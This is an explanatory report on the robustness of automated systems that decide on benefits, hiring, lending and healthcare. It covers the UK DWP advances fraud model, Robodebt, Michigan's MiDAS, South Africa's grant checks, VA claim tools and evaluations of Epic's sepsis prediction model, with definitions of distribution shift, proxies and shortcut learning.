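# Robustness of AI systems that make or support decisions about people

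## What automated decisions are and what robustness means

Automated decision systems make decisions about individual people, or give a score, flag or recommendation to someone who does. Public agencies use them to process benefit claims and look for fraud, employers use them to screen job applicants, and lenders use them to estimate who will repay. Robustness is the degree to which such a system keeps working as intended when inputs, people, conditions or components differ from those its developers built and tested it with. It matters most to the affected person, meaning the person a decision is about, who usually didn't choose the system and doesn't operate it.

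Evidence on how widespread these systems are is fragmentary. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) lists hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice as fields where algorithms are replacing individual human judgement. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that more than 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) analysed 200 government uses of AI in 2025 and found AI most common in public services, the justice system and citizen participation, according to a summary by AOC, a Catalan public agency (*The OECD's "Governing with Artificial Intelligence" report analyzes 200 real-world use cases*). The UK government's public register of algorithmic tools held 125 entries in April 2026, all but nine of them added since the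 start of 2025 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Publication became mandatory across government only in 2024, so that growth probably reflects disclosure more than adoption. In an OECD (2025) survey of 27 countries, only 40% of people thought that government use of AI to process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users.

### One benefit claim, from record to appeal

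A person in the UK who has lost her job might claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. If she has bills to pay before the first regular payment arrives, she can ask for an advance, a repayable sum no larger than that first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Before DWP pays her, a computer model rates her request for fraud risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes most of this process.

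Her claim data goes to the model in real time. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests, but withholds the details of that data. The model returns a score, the estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. Somebody must set a threshold, the score that triggers an action. Requests above the threshold go to DWP staff for review, as the barristers' magazine Counsel explains. A DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The employee receives no risk rating and does not know that a model produced the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests, so that a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt.

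The record has much less on notice and appeal. DWP tells claimants in its privacy policy, in general terms, that it may process their data with artificial intelligence. There is no mention in the record of telling a claimant that the model picked out her request, and the reviewing employee could not tell her because the employee does not know either. She can appeal a refusal in the ordinary way, but there is no separate process for the model. She can also make another request, and her underlying claim for Universal Credit continues.

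The decision system is this whole chain, from records to appeal. An accurate model does not help a claimant whose record is wrong or whose reviewer has two minutes for the case. Outsiders cannot easily establish how often the chain goes wrong. Trendall reports that staff rejected around 7,000 of the requests that the model flagged over three years, but DWP withholds the total number flagged. Without that total, they cannot work out how many honest people came under suspicion.

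### Rules, learned models and language models

The middle of the chain can be a fixed rule or a learned model. A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote down, for example "refuse if the applicant's declared savings exceed the limit". Data-matching tools, which compare entries in two databases and raise a flag when they disagree, often work this way. A learned model uses a statistical pattern instead. Its developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure finds the pattern that best separates one outcome from the other; the advances model is of this type. Language models are learned models that are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text. An agency can use one to summarise a case file or recommend an outcome from a letter in the claimant's own words, which neither a rule nor an ordinary scoring model can handle. These differences affect where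 to look for a fault. A fixed rule treats identical inputs identically, and its errors trace back to the rule or the data, whereas a learned model can fail on a new kind of case even when all its code works correctly.

In decision support, a person weighs the system's output before deciding, whereas a fully automated decision takes effect without that step. DWP's process for advances includes both. DWP stresses that a human makes the decision on every referral, but in the same record it also refers to requests "approved automatically". Some requests are therefore approved without a person deciding, though only a person can refuse one.

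In hiring, a system that is meant to support decisions can in effect make them. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications that passed through pymetrics, a company whose learned models score applicants on how they play online games. Scores below 0.5 count as "do not recommend". Employers formally make the choice, but with an average of 2,404 applications per position, a hiring manager was unlikely to look further at the 41.8% that the models did not recommend.

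### The vocabulary of error

The system can make two kinds of mistake at the threshold. A false positive is an honest request that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing being looked for is present, here the share of requests that are fraudulent. It can be very uncertain. DWP, for example, estimates fraud and error in advances at between £0 and £60 million a year, or 0% to 7.5% of the money paid.

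Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 requests with a score of 0.2 are fraudulent.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, divide it into three forms. For advances, the first would be a change in the mix of claimants, as when a large employer closes and many older workers claim for the first time. The second would be a change in the share of fraud, as when an organised group starts filing requests. The third would be a change in how answers relate to fraud. After a redesign of the claim form, for example, answers that used to indicate fraud might come mostly from honest people. Gardner and colleagues add that almost all real shifts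 mix the three in unknown proportions.

### What robustness is, and what it is not

Researchers do not agree on a definition of robustness. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) summarised around 370 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and concluded that the notion is ill-defined. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) gives a typical current definition, in which a model is robust if its predictions stay reliable under "specified changes" to the data it receives. The changes have to be specified, for example as missing fields or a new region, because nobody can test a claim of robustness that doesn't name one. However, this definition covers only the model. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that machine-learning research mostly studies models, while the law regulates systems.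 The whole system matters to the claimant, including the review and the appeal.

Robustness is easy to confuse with average accuracy, reliability and security. Average accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right, usually on cases much like the training data. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, defines reliability as satisfactory performance under unaltered conditions and keeps "robustness" for changed ones. Security concerns deliberate attack. Nolte and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as placing accidental disturbance under robustness and intentional manipulation under cybersecurity, although machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both.

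Fairness, which concerns how a system treats different people or groups, overlaps with robustness. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) describes "robustness bias": if one group's cases lie closer to the model's dividing line, small changes in the input will flip that group's outcomes more easily. Two groups can therefore have equal error rates in testing, yet one will fare worse once the data gets noisier.

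The usual measure of robustness is a subtraction. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) writes E(S) for the performance of a system S and E(δ(S)) for its performance after some change δ to the data or another component, and measures robustness by the difference between them. Take performance on ordinary test cases minus performance on changed ones, for two invented systems:

System A: 90% − 78% = 12 points lost.  
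System B: 71% − 70% = 1 point lost.

System B is far more robust by this measure, although System A performs better in both conditions. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) counts even a model that performs equally poorly everywhere as robust. Such a model fails a definition that requires a system to keep performing *as intended*, but its performance gap is still zero, so a gap is of little use without the two figures used to calculate it.

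Measured gaps vary widely. Gardner and colleagues assembled 15 prediction tasks from real records and surveys, then tested models on people or places that the training data left out. The accuracy of well-tuned conventional models fell by 2.39 percentage points for predicting who receives food stamps in a new region, by 14.46 points for predicting public health insurance coverage among people with a different disability status, and by 22.58 points for predicting repayment of home-equity credit by borrowers at a different level of estimated risk. (The paper reports these losses as negative numbers because it subtracts in the opposite order.) The researchers kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so these figures show how large a loss can be but not how often one occurs.

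Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) used three of the same tasks to test nine models pre-trained on large collections of tables. It reports losses between 0.003 and 0.060 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The type of shift mattered more than how the model was pre-trained.

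More accurate models tend to be more robust, but measuring accuracy is a poor substitute for testing robustness. In the experiments of *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), performance on a task explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently models answered when the input changed in form but not in meaning. Gardner and colleagues likewise found that models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do better after a shift. These findings are a decent reason to prefer the more accurate of two models. But rewording is a mild change, and in TableShift, ordinary accuracy predicted the shifted result almost perfectly only when combined with the change in how common the outcome was, which an agency rarely knows in advance.

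### What an average conceals

A system that is 95% accurate and makes ten decisions about each of 1,000 people will make about 500 errors. If the errors fall at random, about 600 people get no wrong decisions, most of the rest get one or two, and practically nobody gets ten. If the errors always fall on the same people, the accuracy is still 95%, but 50 people get the wrong decision every time and the other 950 never do.

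Breaking average accuracy down by group recovers some of the information the average leaves out, such as whether the model serves one group worse and whether a change to the model helps that group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports a model with 79.64% accuracy on average and 66.80% for the group it served worst. Adjusting the model raised the worst group's accuracy by more than ten percentage points but changed the average by only a quarter of a point.

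DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), says the model is about three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk. For some age groups, the model flagged requests more often than for the comparison group of 35-to-44-year-olds, and those flags were correct less often. A flag counted as correct if the reviewer refused the advance, which is evidence of fraud but not proof. Non-UK nationals were also more likely to be referred, and their referred requests were refused at the same rate as those of UK nationals. DWP treats the equal refusal rates as an equivalence, but if more people are referred and the same share of referrals is mistaken, an honest non-UK claimant is more likely to face a needless check. The IMA, a UK watchdog on citizens' rights, records in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it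 looked into nationality concerns and took no further action. DWP promised to retrain the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could check, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

Group figures still do not show whether the same individuals lose repeatedly. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed counting the people who meet failure from every decision-maker and comparing that count with the number expected if failures were unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues could look for this pattern in their hiring data because each applicant had one identifier across employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than chance would produce. In the researchers' simulation, an applicant would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions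 were independent. The study establishes that rejections by one vendor's models cluster on the same people, but it did not test whether the games predict job performance, so it does not show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such clustering shuts out more people overall. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates, one person is left without a job, whichever algorithms the firms use. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every firm hires anybody above a set score, but they consider this unrealistic for jobs. It is realistic for benefits. A claimant qualifies by meeting conditions and does not compete with other claimants for a place, so nobody else gains what she loses through a wrongful refusal. She also has nowhere else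 to apply, because only DWP pays Universal Credit in Great Britain.

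## Wrong records, wrong rules and wrong targets

Some of the best-documented failures in benefits administration came from software that applied fixed rules rather than making predictions. The software worked as its programmers intended, but the results were wrong because the records were out of date or because the rules relied on inferences that the records didn't support. A learned model can also go wrong because of bad records, or because its developers trained it to predict only a proxy for what the agency wants to know. Testing whether software follows its specification won't detect any of these faults.

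### Records that are out of date or incomplete

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the covid pandemic. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month to each of around 8.5 million adults with monthly incomes below R624. The South African Social Security Agency vets applicants with two automated checks that follow fixed rules. One searches for the applicant in government databases, such as those of the tax authority and the unemployment insurance fund. The other uses bank data to determine how much money the applicant received that month.

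The database check goes wrong when a person's circumstances change before the database is updated. Someone who lost her job last month may still be on file as employed. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) sets out the main evidence on this point from the two organisations that challenged the grant's rules, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants. A university research unit had learned from officials in 2021 that the unemployment data were more than a year old. Because South Africans move in and out of work quickly, the researchers estimated that 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million of 13 million, were wrongly rejected. They inferred this figure from the age of the data and did not count actual mistaken refusals, and the grant's rules have changed since.

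At the appeal hearing in August 2026, the state's lawyer acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that those people could appeal and have their information corrected, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The regulations before the High Court made that difficult. They barred applicants from using evidence on appeal that they had not supplied with the original application, and the online form had no place for extra documents. An appeal could therefore mean checking the same outdated record again. The state conceded in the High Court that this process was too narrow.

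In Michigan, a largely rule-based computer system called MiDAS determined that people had committed unemployment fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). Michigan's fraud penalties were the highest in the country, at four times the sum in question. The state's unemployment agency also took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Some of the accused faced criminal charges, and in 2017 the state dropped the charges against 186 people.

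MiDAS was wrong less often when staff had some part in the case, but nearly half of its fraud findings were still wrong, so staff involvement was a poor safeguard. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5% partway through a second batch of about 28,000 cases, while the Associated Press (2017) put it at about 44%. The error rate may have been lower because staff caught some of the errors, or because they handled a different mix of cases.

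The agency finished its review in August 2017. The review covered 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people (MIRS News Service), in which the agency had imposed a penalty and nobody had appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of those cases, or 70%, and began refunding US$20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017). Counting successful appeals against MiDAS would not have revealed any of these errors. The agency had stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, and in February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to formalize its new practices (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

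The reviews established how often MiDAS was wrong but not why. Officials refused to explain the false accusations, and would neither confirm nor deny a problem with data that the agency had moved from a 30-year-old mainframe. Government Technology reported evidence of problems with the data in appeal decisions and internal agency records. If so, MiDAS was at least partly a case of rules applied to damaged records, which is why it is listed here, though its rules may also have been at fault.

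### The Veterans Affairs dispute

The person making a decision may also see only part of a record that is complete in the archive. In December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a tool for disability claims called Automated Decision Support. The tool gathers a veteran's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It also orders a medical examination if it finds too little evidence. A human rater uses the summary as a reference when deciding the claim. It is unclear whether any part of the tool is a learned model.

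The law requires the department to help veterans gather their evidence. The department counted more than 66,000 failures to do so in the 2021 fiscal year and over 329,000 in 2026, according to an investigation that KSL published from The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. Over the same period, the share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back rose from 23% to 35%. Use of the tool also grew, from nearly 300,000 decisions in 2023 to 50,000 a month by April 2026.

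The department denies that the tool is causing errors. Its press secretary attributed the increase to appeals, because the number of denials that veterans took to higher-level review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. This accounts for much of the increase but not all of it. If nothing else had changed, four times as many reviews would have turned 66,000 errors into about 264,000, and the actual count was 329,000. The difference is only approximate, because the department's comparison starts a year earlier than the error count. More reviews also would not by themselves raise the share of decisions that reviewers send back. The press secretary did not address this point when The Beam raised it.

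The rising share doesn't show that the tool is to blame either. The department records these errors only when a veteran appeals, so the figures depend on who appeals. If more veterans with strong cases began asking for reviews, the share sent back would rise even if the department's work stayed the same. The figures also combine human and automated errors, and the tool handles only certain medical conditions. A department official told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94%, the highest in two years. That figure doesn't depend on who appeals, because it comes from a sample of both approvals and denials, but it covers claims in general and doesn't measure the tool's accuracy separately.

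Individual cases show that the tool can fail. In 2025 the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the service treatment records of a veteran whose asthma claim the department had denied without an asthma examination. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. These cases and complaints don't show how common the problem is. To find out, the department would need to draw a random sample of claims, including those that nobody appealed, and compare error rates with and without the tool for the same conditions.

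### Rules that misuse a correct record

South Africa's bank check had a different problem from its database check. The bank's record of a deposit may be accurate, but the rule treated any deposit as income. A woman with no income who received R700 from her sister to buy medicine for their mother would exceed the R624 limit and lose that month's grant. Loans and one-off gifts had the same effect. The organisations that sued also alleged that the check counted payments within a household twice.

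Twala ruled in January 2025 that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work or investments, and that "financial support" means support the person has a right to. He also held that there was no good reason to make poor people apply only online. The ruling invalidated the regulations that authorised the bank and database checks, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

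The National Treasury argues that no other method proves an individual's income as reliably, and that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud. The state also argued that the narrower meaning of income could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. Twala answered that the state could not save money by adopting a reading that shut out people entitled to the grant. The lawyer for the two organisations argued on appeal that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly.

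The number of people the checks excluded is hard to determine. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect, and the Wits University article attributes the fall to the digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have reduced approvals under any process. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by late November, and the government was holding back its plans for a permanent replacement for the grant until the ruling (allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

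### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear case of a wrong rule applied to correct records. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It used no learned model. The computer took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the averaged income was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared earnings.

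For example, someone might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half. Australia assesses benefits by the fortnight, and a year has 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$13,000 total |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 | A$13,000 total |

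She correctly reported no income while on benefits, and the tax office's figure is also correct. But averaging wrongly attributes A$500 of income to each benefit fortnight, or A$6,500 in total. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplification of the real rules), she would appear to owe A$250 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$3,250 in total, even though she was paid the correct amount.

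Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explained in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to earn so steadily, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up. Many people claim benefits because their income has changed. The government applied a rule that needs steady earnings to a population in which they are unusual, so this was a failure of robustness as well as of law.

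The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). Some of those affected went without food. Two young men, the sons of Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. The government twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, for a debt of more than A$14,000.

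The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission had heard that officials ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reported that Commissioner Catherine Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its illegality. The scheme ran for more than four years, even though its arithmetic was simple enough for anyone to check.

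In 2020 the government agreed to a compensation settlement that news reports valued at A$1.2 billion, counting repayments as well as interest. The interest came to A$112 million, including legal costs, under the terms the Federal Court approved in June 2021 (Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement after the Royal Commission revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme.

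The court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people the scheme affected had registered for a share, an average of A$3,800 each (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), almost nine years after the scheme ended.

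### A rule that can only say yes

Separately from the disability tool, the VA uses fixed rules to decide some claims by survivors of veterans who died from a condition linked to their service. The system reads death certificates and application forms and grants the benefit if the claim meets every rule, sometimes with no human involvement. Claims it can't grant go to an employee, so applicants never receive an automated refusal. This makes the design much safer for them than Robodebt's.

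The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample of 160 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024 and found nine with errors that affected payments. From this sample, the inspectors estimated that the roughly 8,100 grants in that year led to at least US$2.7 million in wrong payments, a deliberately cautious lower bound. The central estimate was US$6.7 million, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only nine errors.

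In one case, the system approved payments totalling US$22,692 within two days because it failed to distinguish hypertension from pulmonary hypertension. Only a medical opinion could have linked the two. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, describes all the wrong payments as overpayments. However, the inspectors' total also includes underpayments, such as cases where the system left out an allowance for a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver.

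The letters were much worse than the payments. Nearly every decision failed to list the evidence properly, and at least 7,000 letters omitted the findings in the survivor's favour, which bind the department if it looks at the claim again. A department analyst reported the missing evidence in April 2020, but the department closed the report that month without fixing the problem. Its quality checks covered whether the system had reached the right outcome, but not everything the law requires in a letter.

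The department maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, although its own quality staff agreed with the inspectors about the errors they identified. It also argues that checklists for human work are used to find inconsistencies between employees, which a rule-based system doesn't have. That is true, but the same consistency means that a faulty template omits the evidence from every letter, not just from some as a careless employee would.

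The same office found a related fault in automated burial benefits. An estimated 83% of 12,500 claims contained an error, and 16% led to underpayments worth about US$1.9 million, according to MeriTalk. The title of the VA Office of Inspector General's report, *Delays in Pension Automation Updates*, suggests that the errors arose because the department was slow to update the system.

None of this shows that people would do better. In another review, the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that claims processors made at least one error in about 34% of cases where the department proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's disability compensation in 2024. Those cases are harder than the ones the automated system grants, and the inspectors counted different kinds of error, so the rates can't be compared directly. A fair comparison would require claims processors and the automated system to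 handle the same claims.

### Models that predict a stand-in

A learned model is trained to predict an outcome, called the target. Often nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so developers use a proxy, something they can measure instead.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the best-known example in 2019. They studied an algorithm that US health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it used past health costs as a proxy for need. On average, the US spends more on white patients. The algorithm therefore gave white patients higher scores than Black patients with the same health profile, so white patients received more help, according to Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

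A more accurate model would not have solved this. One patient might see specialists regularly and cost US$10,000 a year, while another with identical illnesses can't take time off work for appointments and costs US$6,000. A model that predicted costs perfectly would still rank the first patient above the second, and it would pass any test against actual costs. Evaluators would see the fault only if they compared the scores with a measure of illness. Predicting illness directly is better but still imperfect, since recorded diagnoses also depend on who gets to see a doctor.

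The UK model for benefit advances may have a similar weakness. Its training data is undisclosed, but if the past outcomes in it were reviewers' refusals, the model learned to predict refusals, which only partly overlap with fraud.

Fixed rules also use proxies. Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank funds, ranks families for cash transfers by estimated poverty. Human Rights Watch found that owning a car lowers a family's chances of receiving a transfer, and that owning one less than five years old disqualifies the family. Car ownership is a reasonable sign of wealth in some places, but where a poor family needs a car to fetch water or get to work, the rule treats an expense of being poor as evidence of wealth.

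Even with the right target, how developers collect the labels (the answers attached to the training examples) can change how severe the model is. Aparna Balagopalan, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues tested this with rules such as an office dress code, a school's meal standards, and an online forum's ban on certain negative comments. They had people label the same kind of material in two ways. In the first, annotators only described what they saw, for example "short skirt", and the researchers then marked the image as a violation because the dress code banned short skirts. In the second, annotators read the code and judged for themselves whether the outfit broke it.

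The models trained on descriptions found more violations under the same rule. The researchers suggest that people are more lenient when they know they are judging somebody, because a mistaken judgement, unlike a mistaken description, can hurt a person. Words like "short" are also vague, and someone applying a rule can make allowances that are lost when the description is reduced to a yes or no.

If the aim is to reproduce how people would apply the rule, descriptive labels are the wrong training data, and the model's accuracy on those labels won't reveal the mismatch. One could still defend the harsher model by arguing that it applies the written rule literally and leaves out the annotators' sympathies, some of which may be unfair. But developers who reuse an old set of descriptions to save money can make a system stricter without anyone deciding to. Data on reoffending can have the same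 problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a new offence.

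## People and conditions unlike the training data

A model trained on accurate records to predict the right target can still fail on people or conditions that its training data did not cover. Hundreds of US hospitals use one model with this problem to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and independent researchers have tested it repeatedly.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for everything a model receives about a person, such as age, income or blood pressure, and y for the outcome, such as repaying a loan. The joint distribution P(x,y) describes how common each combination of x and y is. There are two ways to break it into parts:

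P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is the mix of people, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for people with given characteristics. P(y) is the base rate of the outcome, and P(x|y) is the mix of characteristics among people with a given outcome. Gardner and colleagues distinguish three forms of shift, which correspond to changes in different ones of these distributions.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses credit-card records from Taiwan, in which people with graduate degrees have higher credit limits than other customers and different payment patterns. A bank that trained its model mostly on the other customers would have little evidence about people with graduate degrees, even if a given limit and payment history meant the same risk for everyone.

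In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes while the distribution of features given the outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, sepsis might be three times as common in one hospital as in another, although patients who have it show the same signs in both. A model trained on data from the first hospital will overstate the risk in the second.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome y given the inputs x. When a recession begins, a loan applicant with the same job and salary as last year's applicants may be more likely to lose that job and default.

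The type of shift depends partly on which inputs the model receives. *When to Trust a PFN* also splits a Portuguese bank's telemarketing records at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. A model that receives those two indicators now gets unfamiliar inputs, which is covariate shift. A model without them would receive the same customer details as before, but the customers might respond differently, which is concept shift.

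A lender can detect a change in its applicants' characteristics, P(x), from new applications alone. To confirm a change in how likely applicants with the same characteristics are to repay, P(y|x), it has to wait until it knows who repaid, which may take years.

### Shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that happened to be correlated with the outcome in its training data. Doctors who suspect sepsis order a blood culture and start antibiotics, so these orders are correlated with sepsis in hospital records. A model can therefore appear to predict sepsis by detecting that doctors already suspect it, which is no use as an early warning.

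Ordinary tests can't show which cue a model relies on if the test data contain the same pattern as the training data. A model that detects infection from early changes in pulse and breathing might score as well on complete hospital stays as one that relies on antibiotic orders. This problem is called underspecification because the data don't determine which cue the model uses. To tell the two models apart, researchers need cases where the cues don't appear together, such as the hours before any doctor suspected an infection.

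Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model using the scores it had given 77,000 hospitalised adults. They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, a measure called AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

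Earlier prediction is harder for any model, so the fall doesn't prove that this one used a shortcut. But the first version did use antibiotics as an input, and a score of 0.53 means it was almost useless before doctors acted.

### The first Epic model in hospitals

Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, built the first version of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This version was a fairly simple statistical model that added up weighted inputs. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

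*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, excluding scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it found, was 33%.

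The model nevertheless flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had treated most of those cases promptly without the model's help, so it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Much of the gap between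 0.83 and 0.63 may therefore come from the choice of target, and not only from distribution shift. This is the same kind of fault as using health costs as a measure of health needs.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A review of studies up to August 2025 found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

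### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Three evaluations followed in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) studied four US health systems where the model was already sending alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) tested it silently at Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern US, so clinicians never saw the scores. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) also tested it silently, but without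 retraining it on local patients.

| Study | Version | Hospital encounters | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, retrained locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, retrained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
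| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, as supplied | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The thresholds differ between rows, and the 2021 study defined sepsis differently from the other three. The best evidence of improvement comes from the four-system study, which ran both versions on the same patients. The second version did better at every site, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, but most alerts were still false.

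The second version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In the four-system study, its AUROC fell by only about 0.02 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered a relevant test or antibiotics. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Dutta and colleagues concluded that performance did not fall significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, but their results show a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

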